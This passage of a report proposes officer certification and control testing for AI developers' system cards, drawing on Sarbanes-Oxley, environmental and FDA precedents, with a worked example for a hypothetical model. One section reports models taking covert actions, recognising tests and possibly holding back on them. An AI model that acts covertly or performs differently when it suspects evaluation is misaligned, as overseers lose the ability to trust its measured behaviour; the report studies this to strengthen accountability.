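Suppose the tester draws 25 of the 300 records at random and finds no exceptions. Some of the other 275 may still have failed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 25 records all pass is (1 − *p*)²⁵. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in ten:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.10

*p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) = 0.088

The tester can therefore say, with 90 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9 percent. That still leaves room for about 26 failures among the 300 records. (The formula treats the supply of records as unlimited. An exact calculation for 300 records gives 25.)

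If the tester finds one exception, the formula has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.10

Trial and error gives *p* = 0.147, or about 44 records in 300. One missing confirmation raises the upper limit from 9 percent to 15 percent.

For a stricter result, the tester needs 59 clean records to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. If the rate were 5 percent, the probability of finding no failures would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, in 59 records, compared with 0.95⁵⁸, or 0.0510, in 58.

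| Records checked | Exceptions | Confidence | Failure rate is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0 | 90% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 1 | 90% | 14.7% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% | 5.0% |

The tester should decide how to handle exceptions before drawing the sample. A tester who finds an exception, draws a new sample of 25 and reports only the clean sample can no longer claim 90 percent confidence.

Random sampling works well for routine checks, where one failure among hundreds does little harm, but badly for material claims. A random sample of 25 of the 300 records has a one in twelve chance of including B-14, the record that matters most. Larkfield should check every record behind its 18 material claims and sample only the rest.

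A sample from the register can show that the cited records are in order, but it can't reveal a result that nobody entered. To find missing results, the tester also has to start from the computer logs of test runs and check that each relevant run was entered in the register.

### Grading the failures

Financial auditors and the SEC sort control failures into three grades. A deficiency exists when a control's design, or the way staff carry it out, does not let them prevent or catch misstatements in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve attention from those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught.

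The grade depends on what could have happened. Larkfield caught B-14 in time only by luck, so the narrow search is still a material weakness.

| What the tester found | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmation for a general coding score came two days late | Deficiency | The score was right, and no safety decision depended on it |
| Three owners of safeguard claims confirmed before engineers had finished the final version | Significant deficiency | The claims could describe a different model, but the recheck on release day would probably catch a difference |
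| The search for contrary results covered only one team | Material weakness | A false threshold finding could reach the public with nothing else to stop it |

The release-day recheck lowers the grade in the second row because it is a separate control that could catch the same error. Larkfield could lower the grade in the third row in a similar way, by asking the head of every testing team in writing whether they know of a result that contradicts a material claim. Before relying on this control, the tester would have to confirm that the team heads receive the question and answer it.

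The last step is to report the weaknesses. Section 302 requires officers to report weaknesses in financial controls that fall in the two higher grades to the auditors and the audit committee. While a material weakness remains open, managers may not call those controls effective and must disclose the weakness to investors. Larkfield could adopt the same rules for its system cards. It would report weaknesses in the two higher grades to the chief executive and the board committee on safety, and would not tell readers that it has verified its claims while a material weakness affects them.

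A company that grades its own failures has an incentive to grade them leniently. If it records its reason for each grade, as in the table, a later reviewer can at least dispute that reason.

### Every quarter, or every release

The quarterly evaluation under Rule 13a-15 can come long after a release. If Larkfield publishes a system card on the first day of a quarter, the certified report for that quarter is not due for about 130 days.

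The gap may widen because the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026). The proposal would keep the officers' certificates, but there would be fewer of them (EIN Presswire, *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*). A card published on the first day of the half-year could then come out more than seven months before the next certified report. In late November, four accounting scholars argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

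Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, a developer on the half-yearly schedule could replace a model before any officer certified a report covering the period of its release.

Larkfield should therefore keep the quarterly evaluation and add evaluations triggered by specific events. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing more often after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or the crossing of a danger threshold. Controls over published claims need a slightly different list of triggers, and the deadlines below are only a starting point.

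| Trigger | What Larkfield tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a substantial change to an old one | Every record behind a material claim, and the search for contrary results | Before the card comes out |
| New tools, wider access or different safeguards for a released model | The claims that depend on the change | Before the change takes effect |
| A result or incident that contradicts a published material claim | The control that should have caught it, for every current card | Five working days |
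| A reorganisation that gives a control to another team | A fresh walkthrough of that control | Before the next release |
| The end of a quarter | A random sample of the other records, and the repairs to earlier failures | Before the officers certify the quarterly report |

The reorganisation trigger is easy to overlook. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and such growth creates new teams that nobody has told about the existing procedures. Larkfield's material weakness arose because a second team was running biological tests and the evaluation lead did not know to include that team in the search.

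### Provision 29 in the United Kingdom

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code now calls for a listed company's board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The declaration covers operational, compliance and reporting controls as well as financial ones. The board must also describe how it reviewed the controls, which ones were not working, and what it is doing about those. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the Code, which works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company may depart from a provision if it gives its reasons. Provision 29 applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027.

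The UK code makes the whole board responsible, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley puts the duty on the chief executive and chief financial officer, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code overview*. The old code already asked boards to review all material controls, but few companies reported on that basis. In a 2023 FRC sample of 100 companies, 57 went beyond financial controls and 27 covered all material controls.

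Boards choose which controls are material. The FRC's examples include controls over external reports that could lead investors to act (Mondaq, *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*) and controls over the risks of new technologies such as AI (RSM UK, *Internal controls requirements of the UK Corporate Governance Code*). A UK-listed developer would struggle to argue that the checks on its system cards fit neither example. The large American developers list their shares in the United States, so the code does not bind them.

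In the FRC's 2026 review, 92 of 100 British companies reported some preparation for Provision 29, and 68 mentioned AI somewhere in their risk framework, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). Some of the 68 mentioned AI only as something that makes cyberattacks worse.

The public will learn little from the declarations. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, most companies have identified 30 to 50 material controls, but the FRC does not expect them to list these or describe the tests, and it expects the whole report to fit on two pages. The code does not require outside assurance. The company's auditor reads the declaration for conflicts with the accounts or with what the auditor already knows, but gives no opinion on whether it is right.

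Declaring controls effective as of a single date is a bigger problem for a developer. Suppose Larkfield were a British company whose financial year ended in December. If its control for finding contrary results failed in March, when Wren 3 came out, and the company repaired it in November, the board could properly declare the control effective. The FRC does not expect companies to report a failure they have repaired by the balance sheet date, unless it has already become public. For safety claims, the declaration should cover how the controls worked on the day of each release.

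According to Mondaq's *Reporting Under Provision 29 UK Corporate Governance Code*, the FRC's cybersecurity guidance calls for the declaration to describe how the company checked its defences and what it concluded, but to leave out technical details that would help an attacker. A developer could usefully report in the same way on its checks of the filters that block help with weapons.

### What section 404 cost and achieved

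Researchers have studied section 404, the yearly assessment of financial controls, more closely than any other part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could put off complying. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Iliev compared similar companies on either side of that cut-off. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which was one aim of the law. They also bore real costs, and overall the requirement reduced the market value of small companies.

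In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act in *Accounting Horizons*. They found that its direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, but declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused this was weak, and the research did not settle whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Based on these findings, a company the size of Alphabet could absorb the costs of a similar regime for safety claims much more easily than a developer with a hundred staff.

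In 2012, Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while the errors were occurring, and the share fell over time, so a company's statement that its controls work is weak evidence that they do. Larger companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to have reported the weaknesses. This result is the most worrying for AI developers, many of which are large and often raise money.

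The study could examine only errors that came to light, and a weakness may look more obvious after a restatement than it did at the time. But developers could collect the same evidence about their own controls. Each time Larkfield corrects a published claim, it should record which control failed and the grade that control received in its last evaluation. If most corrections trace back to controls with clean grades, the evaluation is too lenient.

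In another proposal from May 2026, the SEC would limit the auditor's attestation of managers' assessments to companies that have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and have reported to the SEC for at least 60 months. About 81 percent of companies would be exempt, though they make up only 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held value, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. The 60-month rule would apply to companies of any size, so Anthropic could go without an attestation until late 2031.

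The same proposal would affect safety claims more directly. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, pointed out in a comment letter to the SEC that the exempt companies could also omit risk factors from their periodic reports. Officers' certificates now cover what developers tell investors about dangerous models mainly through those reports. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, a newly listed developer could leave out most of this information for five years.

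### Internal audit in AI companies

The internal audit team that Schuett proposes could test these controls. Its head would report to the board, usually through the audit committee. Non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

Schuett suggests that an internal audit team could ask which dangerous capabilities a developer chose not to test for, and whether the people who built a model also interpret its test results. The team could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether employees follow the safety framework or only complete its formal steps. He also proposes making the team a contact point for whistleblowers. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function.

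Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three layers. Model audits check whether tests and filters work, system audits cover matters such as access and monitoring, and governance audits examine who decides what. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but a company can have good written procedures while its technology is failing. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

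This scheme places the accuracy of published statements in the governance layer, so an auditor can do useful work fairly cheaply by comparing Larkfield's card with its records. Finding out whether test B-12 was a good test requires a more expensive audit.

Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. More frequent formal audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one takes weeks of work from both staff and auditors. Gomez and colleagues describe a quicker review that takes six to eight weeks and gives less confidence. Larkfield's release calendar runs for only 15 working days, or three weeks, so internal audit could not complete even the quicker review of a card before publication without delaying the launch. Someone outside the product line, such as the controller, would have to run the pre-release check, and internal audit would later test whether that check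 worked. Automated checks could shorten the wait, for example by comparing the logs of test runs with the register every night, though someone would then have to audit the automation.

How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. An auditor who sees only policies and written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but needs interviews, incident records and messages to learn whether staff carried it out. Auditing the tests requires the raw results, logs and sometimes the model. At Larkfield, an auditor would need the results of the biological tests to compare sentences with scores, but not the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it. Auditors could read the dangerous tasks in a monitored room. If the company refuses some of this access, the auditor should say so in the report and give only limited assurance.

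Few people understand both auditing and frontier models. A developer could recruit auditors from its own safety team, but they should not review controls they recently helped to design. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. They think this combines inside knowledge with credibility, though it requires more coordination. They rated the options by judgement because they had no working example at an AI developer to measure.

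Newly listed companies may also get up to five years to set up internal audit under a New York Stock Exchange proposal, which the Institute of Internal Auditors wants the SEC to reject (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). The institute represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, a developer could make a dozen or more major releases in its first five years on the exchange. The proposal does not cover Anthropic, which trades on Nasdaq.

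### When the controls work and the claim is wrong

Even if Larkfield repairs its search and the next evaluation finds no exceptions, Wren 3 could still be more dangerous than the card claims if the test behind that claim gave the wrong result. Sampling more records would not reveal that error.

One cause is that a model may recognise the test, as Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

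The researchers then read the models' written reasoning, to which OpenAI had given Apollo limited and temporary access. The models often wrote that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed the reasoning to make a model more aware of being tested, it acted covertly less often, and making it less aware had the opposite effect. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. A system card that reported a thirtyfold reduction would match its records exactly but might still mislead readers about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

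Later that month, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one automated test of the model's behaviour, it said in about 13 percent of conversations that it suspected it was being tested. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 13 percent, which measures something different. Neither shows how often a model recognises a test without writing it down.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this can directly bias a finding that it behaves well, but it can bias a capability score only if the model also holds back, for instance because its training has made it cautious about anything that looks like a weapons test.

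Larkfield should report measurement failures separately from control failures. If it grades a weak test as a control deficiency, managers may think a better checklist will fix it. If it leaves weak tests out of the evaluation, the board may read a clean result as proof that the model is safe. The evaluation report could list weak tests under their own heading, with the claims each one affects and the person responsible for improving it.

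A control can still ensure that someone looks for the problem. Larkfield could require testers to search the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and to record how many they found. The control would fail if a tester skipped the search, but not if the tester searched and missed something.

Suppose the search covers record B-14, in which Wren 3 solved 112 of 200 tasks, or 56 percent. In 30 of the tasks the model wrote that it was probably being tested, and it solved only 6 of those. It solved 106 of the other 170, or 62 percent, which is above Larkfield's pass mark of 60. The model may have done worse on the 30 only because the tasks that look most artificial are also the hardest. To find out, Larkfield would have to rewrite those tasks to look like ordinary work and run them again. Until then, even the cautious wording for line 42, that Wren 3 scored below the pass mark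 by a small margin, would leave out something readers need to know.

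## Writing and signing the officer's certificate

Larkfield now has a claims register, a disclosure committee and a first set of test results for its controls, but no senior officer has signed the system card for Wren 3. When a listed company files a quarterly report, its chief executive and chief financial officer each sign a certificate whose wording is fixed by law. Much of that wording would work on a system card, but some of it would mean little there, and the wording does not allow for an unresolved result like the one behind line 42.

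### The section 302 certificate, clause by clause

Section 302 is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It lists six points for the officers to certify, which the SEC's current form arranges in five numbered paragraphs:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need so that its statements do not mislead them.
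3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the accounts and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects.
4. The certifying officers are responsible for the controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them, and have put their conclusions in the report.
5. The officers have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in those controls.

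Paragraph 1 can be used unchanged for a system card. The SEC described the burden of certifying as "reading and thinking critically" about each report, and estimated it at five extra hours for a foreign company's annual report.

Paragraph 2 covers the whole report, including any safety claims in it. Its wording on omissions matters most for a system card, because Larkfield could correctly print the 41 percent score from record B-12, leave out the 56 percent from B-14, and publish a card with no false sentences.

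Paragraph 3 is the hardest to adapt. The SEC reads "fairly present" as a broader test than compliance with accounting rules, so a company can follow every rule and still give investors a distorted picture. But accountants start from a shared body of rules and then ask whether the result is fair. An officer certifying that a card "fairly presents the dangers of the model" would have no shared rules to start from, so only a careless officer would sign it, without knowing what it meant. Readers would learn more from a list of known gaps.

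Paragraph 4 lacks the words "based on my knowledge". If Larkfield's chief executive had never heard of B-14, they could truthfully sign paragraph 2, but not paragraph 4 if the company had no process for reporting such results to senior executives. Paragraph 4 stops officers from benefiting from ignorance they could have prevented.

For a system card, paragraph 5 would have the signers report weaknesses to the board committee on safety and to any outside auditor.

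The SEC does not let officers change the certificate's wording, even if the change seems inconsequential. The current rule, eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, requires whoever holds each office when the company files to sign personally, not through a power of attorney. A newly listed company may leave out the phrases about internal control over financial reporting until that requirement applies to it, so Anthropic's first certificates can be shorter than Alphabet's. According to SEC staff answers that PwC reproduces, officers may drop some paragraphs from the certificate when a company amends a report, but never paragraphs 1 and 2.

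Fixed wording stops lawyers from weakening the certificate a little each year. It also keeps officers from recording doubts on the certificate, so an officer who has one must get it into the report or refuse to sign.

### Section 906 and the penalties

The second certificate comes from the federal criminal code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Section 906 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The required statement has no knowledge qualifier.

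An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer also acted willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so neither covers an honest mistake.

If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, section 304 also requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to repay their bonuses and their profits from selling company shares for the 12 months after the faulty report came out. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that they must repay even if the misconduct was someone else's.

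Larkfield should confine its certificate to the framework duties for which it has dated records. A statement that "Larkfield fully complies with its safety framework" would resemble the section 906 certificate, but many published frameworks contain promises too vague to break, and certifying full compliance with those adds nothing.

### How much the signer has to ask

The knowledge qualifier in section 302 doesn't specify how much an officer must investigate. The SEC said only that it did not mean to change officers' existing duties. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), another federal appeals court held that signing a report that turns out to be false suggests fraud only if red flags should have made the officer suspicious.

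Environmental law sets a clearer standard. Title V of the Clean Air Act requires large sources of air pollution to hold an operating permit, and states run the permit programmes. The Washington Administrative Code (1993) requires a responsible official to certify that each application and report is true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". Federal rules on chemical accidents, in eCFR's *Certification*, use nearly the same words for a plant's risk management plan. These plans usually estimate how a worst-case release would affect people nearby. Certifying one is a good precedent for certifying a threshold finding, because the signer vouches for an analysis of harm that has not happened.

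When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote its hazardous waste rules in 1980, it wanted a fairly senior person to sign, but accepted that such a person might have no first-hand knowledge. It therefore let the signer rely on questioning the people immediately responsible for the information. An EPA certificate in the eCFR also requires the signer to state that staff prepared the document under "a system designed to assure that qualified personnel properly gather and evaluate the information".

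If B-14 were missing, a chief executive who had never heard of the record could still truthfully make the statement about accuracy under section 302, but the environmental standard would also require them to show what questions they had asked. Asking only the head of biological testing might not be enough if the chief executive knew that other teams ran biological tests too.

For Wren 3, a reasonable inquiry might take most of a working day. The card has 18 material claims, and spending ten minutes on the register entry for each takes three hours. The signer then reads the disclosure committee's minutes, the open control weaknesses, and the written answers from the head of every testing team. Finally, the signer asks the people who ran the main tests which finding they trust least and why.

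If a tester reports that the model suspected it was being tested in 30 of 200 tasks, the signer has to find out how that affects the score, because signing without asking would be ignoring a red flag.

### Certificates for technical facts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices based on a notification that the manufacturer files before selling them. The submitter must state that, to the best of their knowledge, they believe all the information is truthful and accurate and omits no material fact. Someone responsible at the company must sign this statement, not a consultant who prepared the file. Companies make the statement for each product rather than each financial quarter, which suits system cards. But FDA reviewers examine the data and can refuse clearance, whereas developers usually publish system cards without any such check.

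Banks and insurers must file a cybersecurity certificate with New York's Department of Financial Services each April. Under the original rule, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a company that found any gap could not certify, even if the gap was minor and quickly fixed, so it had no form it could truthfully file. The department now also accepts an acknowledgement of noncompliance, in which the company lists every section it has materially breached, describes the breach, and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that it has finished them.

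A company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign the certificate, and if the company has no such officer, the senior person responsible for cybersecurity signs in that role, according to myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. Regulators could use the same fallback for an AI developer without a head of safety. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that a signer could be personally liable for a false certificate and that the New York Department of Financial Services expects documented controls behind it. Companies have paid most of the fines so far. Carnival, a cruise operator licensed to sell insurance in New York, paid $5 million in 2022 in a case that included three years of improper certificates.

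Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) included a $5 billion penalty and a new certification requirement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that its privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. They must also certify that the company is not aware of any material noncompliance that it has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. A certificate covering the whole order is due each year.

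The order also sets out what the signers rely on. Zuckerberg relies "solely" on his personal knowledge, on sub-certifications from the staff who run the programme, and on specified summaries and incident reports. He therefore knows exactly what to read, but he also has a reason not to look further. Although he signs on behalf of the company and in his official capacity, the three commissioners who approved the deal said that a false certificate would expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties, and that the order would make it harder for him to claim "plausible deniability" (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019, *In re Facebook, Inc*).

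| Certificate | Signer | Wording | Frequency | Sanction if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, separately | To their knowledge, no material falsehood or omission; they have evaluated the controls | Every quarterly and annual report | SEC action; fraud suits by investors |
| Section 906 | The same two officers, who may share one document | The report "fully complies" and fairly presents the company's condition | Every periodic report with accounts | Up to $1 million and 10 years if knowing; up to $5 million and 20 years if willful |
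| Clean Air Act Title V | A responsible official, usually a senior officer or plant manager | True, accurate and complete, on belief formed after reasonable inquiry | Every application and report; compliance at least yearly | Fine and up to 2 years in prison for a knowing falsehood |
| FDA device notification | A responsible person at the manufacturer | To the best of their knowledge, truthful and accurate, with no material fact omitted | Every notification | Up to 5 years in prison under the general law on false statements to the government |
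| New York cybersecurity | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | Material compliance, or an acknowledgement of where the company fell short | Yearly | Fines on the company; possible personal liability |
| Facebook order | Chief executive and designated compliance officers, for the company | Programme complies; no known material breach that the company has neither corrected nor disclosed | Quarterly, and yearly for the whole order | Civil and criminal penalties |

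### A model certificate for a system card

Larkfield can take the reasonable inquiry from environmental law, the product-by-product timing from the FDA and the record of shortcomings from New York. A certificate built from these parts might read as follows:

> **Certificate for the Wren 3 system card**
>
> 1. *Review.* I have read the card and the register entry for each of its material claims.
> 2. *Inquiry.* I asked the owner of every material claim, and the head of every team that tested the model, whether they knew of any result, finished or unfinished, that would lead a careful reader to doubt the card. I read their answers and followed up each result they reported.
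> 3. *Facts.* Based on my knowledge, and on belief formed after that inquiry, the card's statements of fact agree with Larkfield's records. The card omits no fact that a careful reader would need in order not to be misled.
> 4. *Process.* Larkfield has procedures for bringing test results, including unfavourable ones, to the people who approve the card. On the date below these procedures were [effective / not effective]. Annex A lists every serious weakness still open.
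> 5. *Judgements.* Annex B lists the judgements in the card and who made them. I do not certify that they are correct. I certify that those people hold them for the reasons the card gives, and that I know of no important contrary fact that the card leaves out.
> 6. *Known gaps.* Annex C lists what Larkfield did not test, could not measure or has not resolved, and the claims that each gap affects.
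> 7. *Exceptions.* I do not certify the following claims, for the reasons given. For each, I state who will resolve it and by when.
>
> Signed, dated, with name and office

Paragraph 5 follows the Supreme Court's approach to statements of opinion in *Omnicare*, under which a sincere opinion can still mislead if its basis would surprise readers. The paragraph also keeps the signer from guaranteeing a scientific conclusion that nobody can guarantee.

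Suppose Larkfield's release body decides to launch Wren 3 with the stronger safeguards that the framework requires above the biological threshold, without concluding that the model has crossed it. The main entries in the certificate might then be these:

| Paragraph | Entry for Wren 3 |
|---|---|
| Facts | Wren 3 scored 41 percent on the biological tasks without internet search and 56 percent with it. The pass mark was 60 percent. |
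| Process | Not effective. Until shortly before release, the search for contrary results covered only one team. Larkfield now asks the head of every team, but nobody has yet tested the new step. |
| Judgements | The release body believes that, with the stronger safeguards, the benefits of release outweigh the catastrophic risks. |
| Known gaps | In 30 of the 200 tasks with internet search, the model wrote that it was probably being tested. It solved 62 percent of the others. |
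| Exceptions | Line 42. The signers do not certify that Wren 3 is below the biological threshold. The head of biological testing will rewrite and rerun the 30 tasks within 30 days. |

Larkfield's committee normally removes a claim if nobody can support it two days before release. It cannot remove this one, because California law requires a large developer to summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The card therefore includes both scores and a statement that the question is open, and readers can see from the exception in the certificate that two senior officers would not certify more than that.

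Exceptions need limits, or lawyers will attach one to every claim. Each should name a single claim, give a reason specific to it, and have a deadline. The exception should appear in the card beside the sentence it affects. It does not excuse a false sentence, since California's ban on misleading statements applies even to statements an officer has declined to certify.

Larkfield should keep the evidence against its certificate as well as for it. The Facebook order requires the company to retain any document that contradicts, qualifies or calls into question its compliance. A similar rule would require Larkfield to keep the answers to paragraph 2, including those the signers decided were unimportant.

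Sections 302 and 906 would not apply to this certificate, but the fraud rules could, because an officer who signs a statement has made it personally. Otherwise the officer's liability would be limited. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that US officers are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they take part directly or completely neglect their duty to supervise. To make its voluntary certificate more credible, a developer could add a repayment rule like section 304 to its executives' contracts. The rule should apply only when a false claim results from misconduct, because if any correction triggered repayment, signers would lose money by correcting an error.

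### Who signs

If only the chief executive signs, the certificate has the authority of the person who can move the launch date and fund more testing. But the chief executive usually cannot judge the tests and often has more to gain from the release than anyone else. After a few uneventful releases, signing could become a formality that follows a short briefing.

A head of safety knows more about the evidence than the chief executive does, and would be harder to mislead with a selectively reported score. But they may have no power to delay a release, and the chief executive can replace them. If the head of safety signs alone, the company can launch against their advice and still point to their signature. The head of safety may also have designed the tests, and would then be vouching for their own work.

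If the head of safety and the chief executive both sign, each may assume that the other did the checking. Larkfield can reduce this risk by having them sign separate copies of the same text, as section 302 requires of its two officers, and by having each conduct their own inquiry. A result like B-14 could be missed if they divided the paragraphs to save effort, with the head of safety certifying the facts and the chief executive certifying the process.

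The chief executive should also sign a statement that only someone with authority over the whole company can make: "I gave the testing teams the time and resources they asked for, except as listed here, and I know of no attempt to soften or delay a result."

Each officer must be free to record an exception without the other's consent, and Larkfield should publish both certificates even if they differ. If the head of safety records an exception to line 42 and the chief executive certifies it, readers learn more than they would from a text the two had negotiated. If the head of safety resigns the week before launch, the successor signs, but must repeat the inquiry before they can truthfully sign paragraph 2. Larkfield should accept any delay this causes to the release.

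### What signatures have changed

An SEC order in 2002 gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of certification. On June 27, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large companies to certify their recent accounts by 5:30 p.m. on August 14. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined how share prices responded. If investors learned anything new from the certificates, the shares of companies that certified should have risen by more than the market's movement would predict, and those of companies that missed the deadline should have fallen. They found neither effect. Haslem said in an announcement by Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

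Other researchers studied the same order and disagreed. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that companies whose officers certified gained more than expected on average. They had predicted this because they thought a sworn statement narrows the gap between what managers know and what owners know. The 42 bank holding companies under the order gained an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the day of certification, with most of the gain at banks that signed before the deadline. The gains also varied with how hard a bank's assets were for outsiders to judge.

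Investors may therefore learn most from a certificate when they have little other information about the company. That would favour certificates for AI developers, whose test records outsiders rarely see. But share prices reflect what investors believed over a few days, not whether the statements became more accurate. The method also subtracts overall market movement, so it would miss any benefit that reached most large companies at once.

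Studies of the accounts themselves give more direct evidence. Vermeer, in *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), found that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. Honest companies may have been more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that signing made them honest. India offers a better comparison. After a 2013 law made certification of annual accounts compulsory, the statistical signs that companies were rounding up their annual profits faded. The signs did not fade for quarterly profits, which needed no certificate. The law also changed much else about Indian companies, so certification may explain only part of the improvement.

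The criminal penalties have mattered less than their size suggests. The best-known prosecution involved HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under the Act's certification provision. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a state judge, applying the lower standard of proof in civil cases, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

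Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since, perhaps because they must prove that the officer knew the report was deficient, and an officer who knew that can usually be charged with securities fraud as well. Securities fraud carries a maximum sentence of 25 years. The certificate therefore adds little to a strong criminal case, and it does not help prosecutors who cannot prove knowledge. It matters more in civil cases. In *Jensen*, the appeals court also held that the SEC can sue an officer over a false section 302 certificate.

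In May 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of violating the order that required the certificates, and cited gaps in the privacy programme that the outside assessor had found. It did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate. The assessor's tests of the programme seem to have been more useful to the FTC than the officers' statements about it.

### Objections

The model certificate does not require an officer to claim that a frontier model is safe, which critics can fairly say no officer knows. It covers what the records show, what the signer asked, who holds each judgement and what remains unknown, all of which an attentive officer can find out. In 1980 the EPA accepted the same limit on what an officer can know, and plants have filed certified risk plans for decades. Still, many readers want a senior officer to say that the model is below the threshold, and the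 certificate will leave some of them unsatisfied.

Officers who sign may also want to publish less. A lawyer can make any card easier to certify by deleting numbers, and the judge in the SolarWinds case treated precise statements as riskier than general praise. The clause on omissions helps only if a partial account would mislead, so a company could avoid it by dropping the subject. Larkfield can make such deletions visible by listing them in the certificate with a reason for each. For example, if the card for its previous model had 24 material claims and six of them have no counterpart among the 18 for Wren 3, the certificate could list those six. This wouldn't help with a company's first certified card, which has no earlier one to compare with. A regulator that sets minimum contents, as New York's new office may be able to do, would give stronger protection.

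The HealthSouth case shows why junior staff might fear certification. Several of the company's finance chiefs went to prison, while a jury acquitted the chief executive they said had directed them. The same could happen with sub-certifications at an AI developer, where the head of biological testing might have to answer for a decision made several levels above. Paragraph 2 guards against this by requiring senior signers to ask their questions in writing and keep the answers. If a tester reported B-14 and the chief executive signed anyway, there would be a record of it. This protection fails if managers discourage written answers, so testers should be able to send a copy of theirs directly to the board committee.

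The objection about weak science is the hardest to answer. A chief executive's signature may make readers trust a threshold finding more, but it does not improve the test behind it. Rohit Chopra, who voted against the Facebook settlement, made a related complaint about documentation in general. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, he compared the order to a rule telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. Larkfield is open to the same criticism because its framework has no rule for borderline results. It could honestly certify that the threshold question is unresolved and still release the model.

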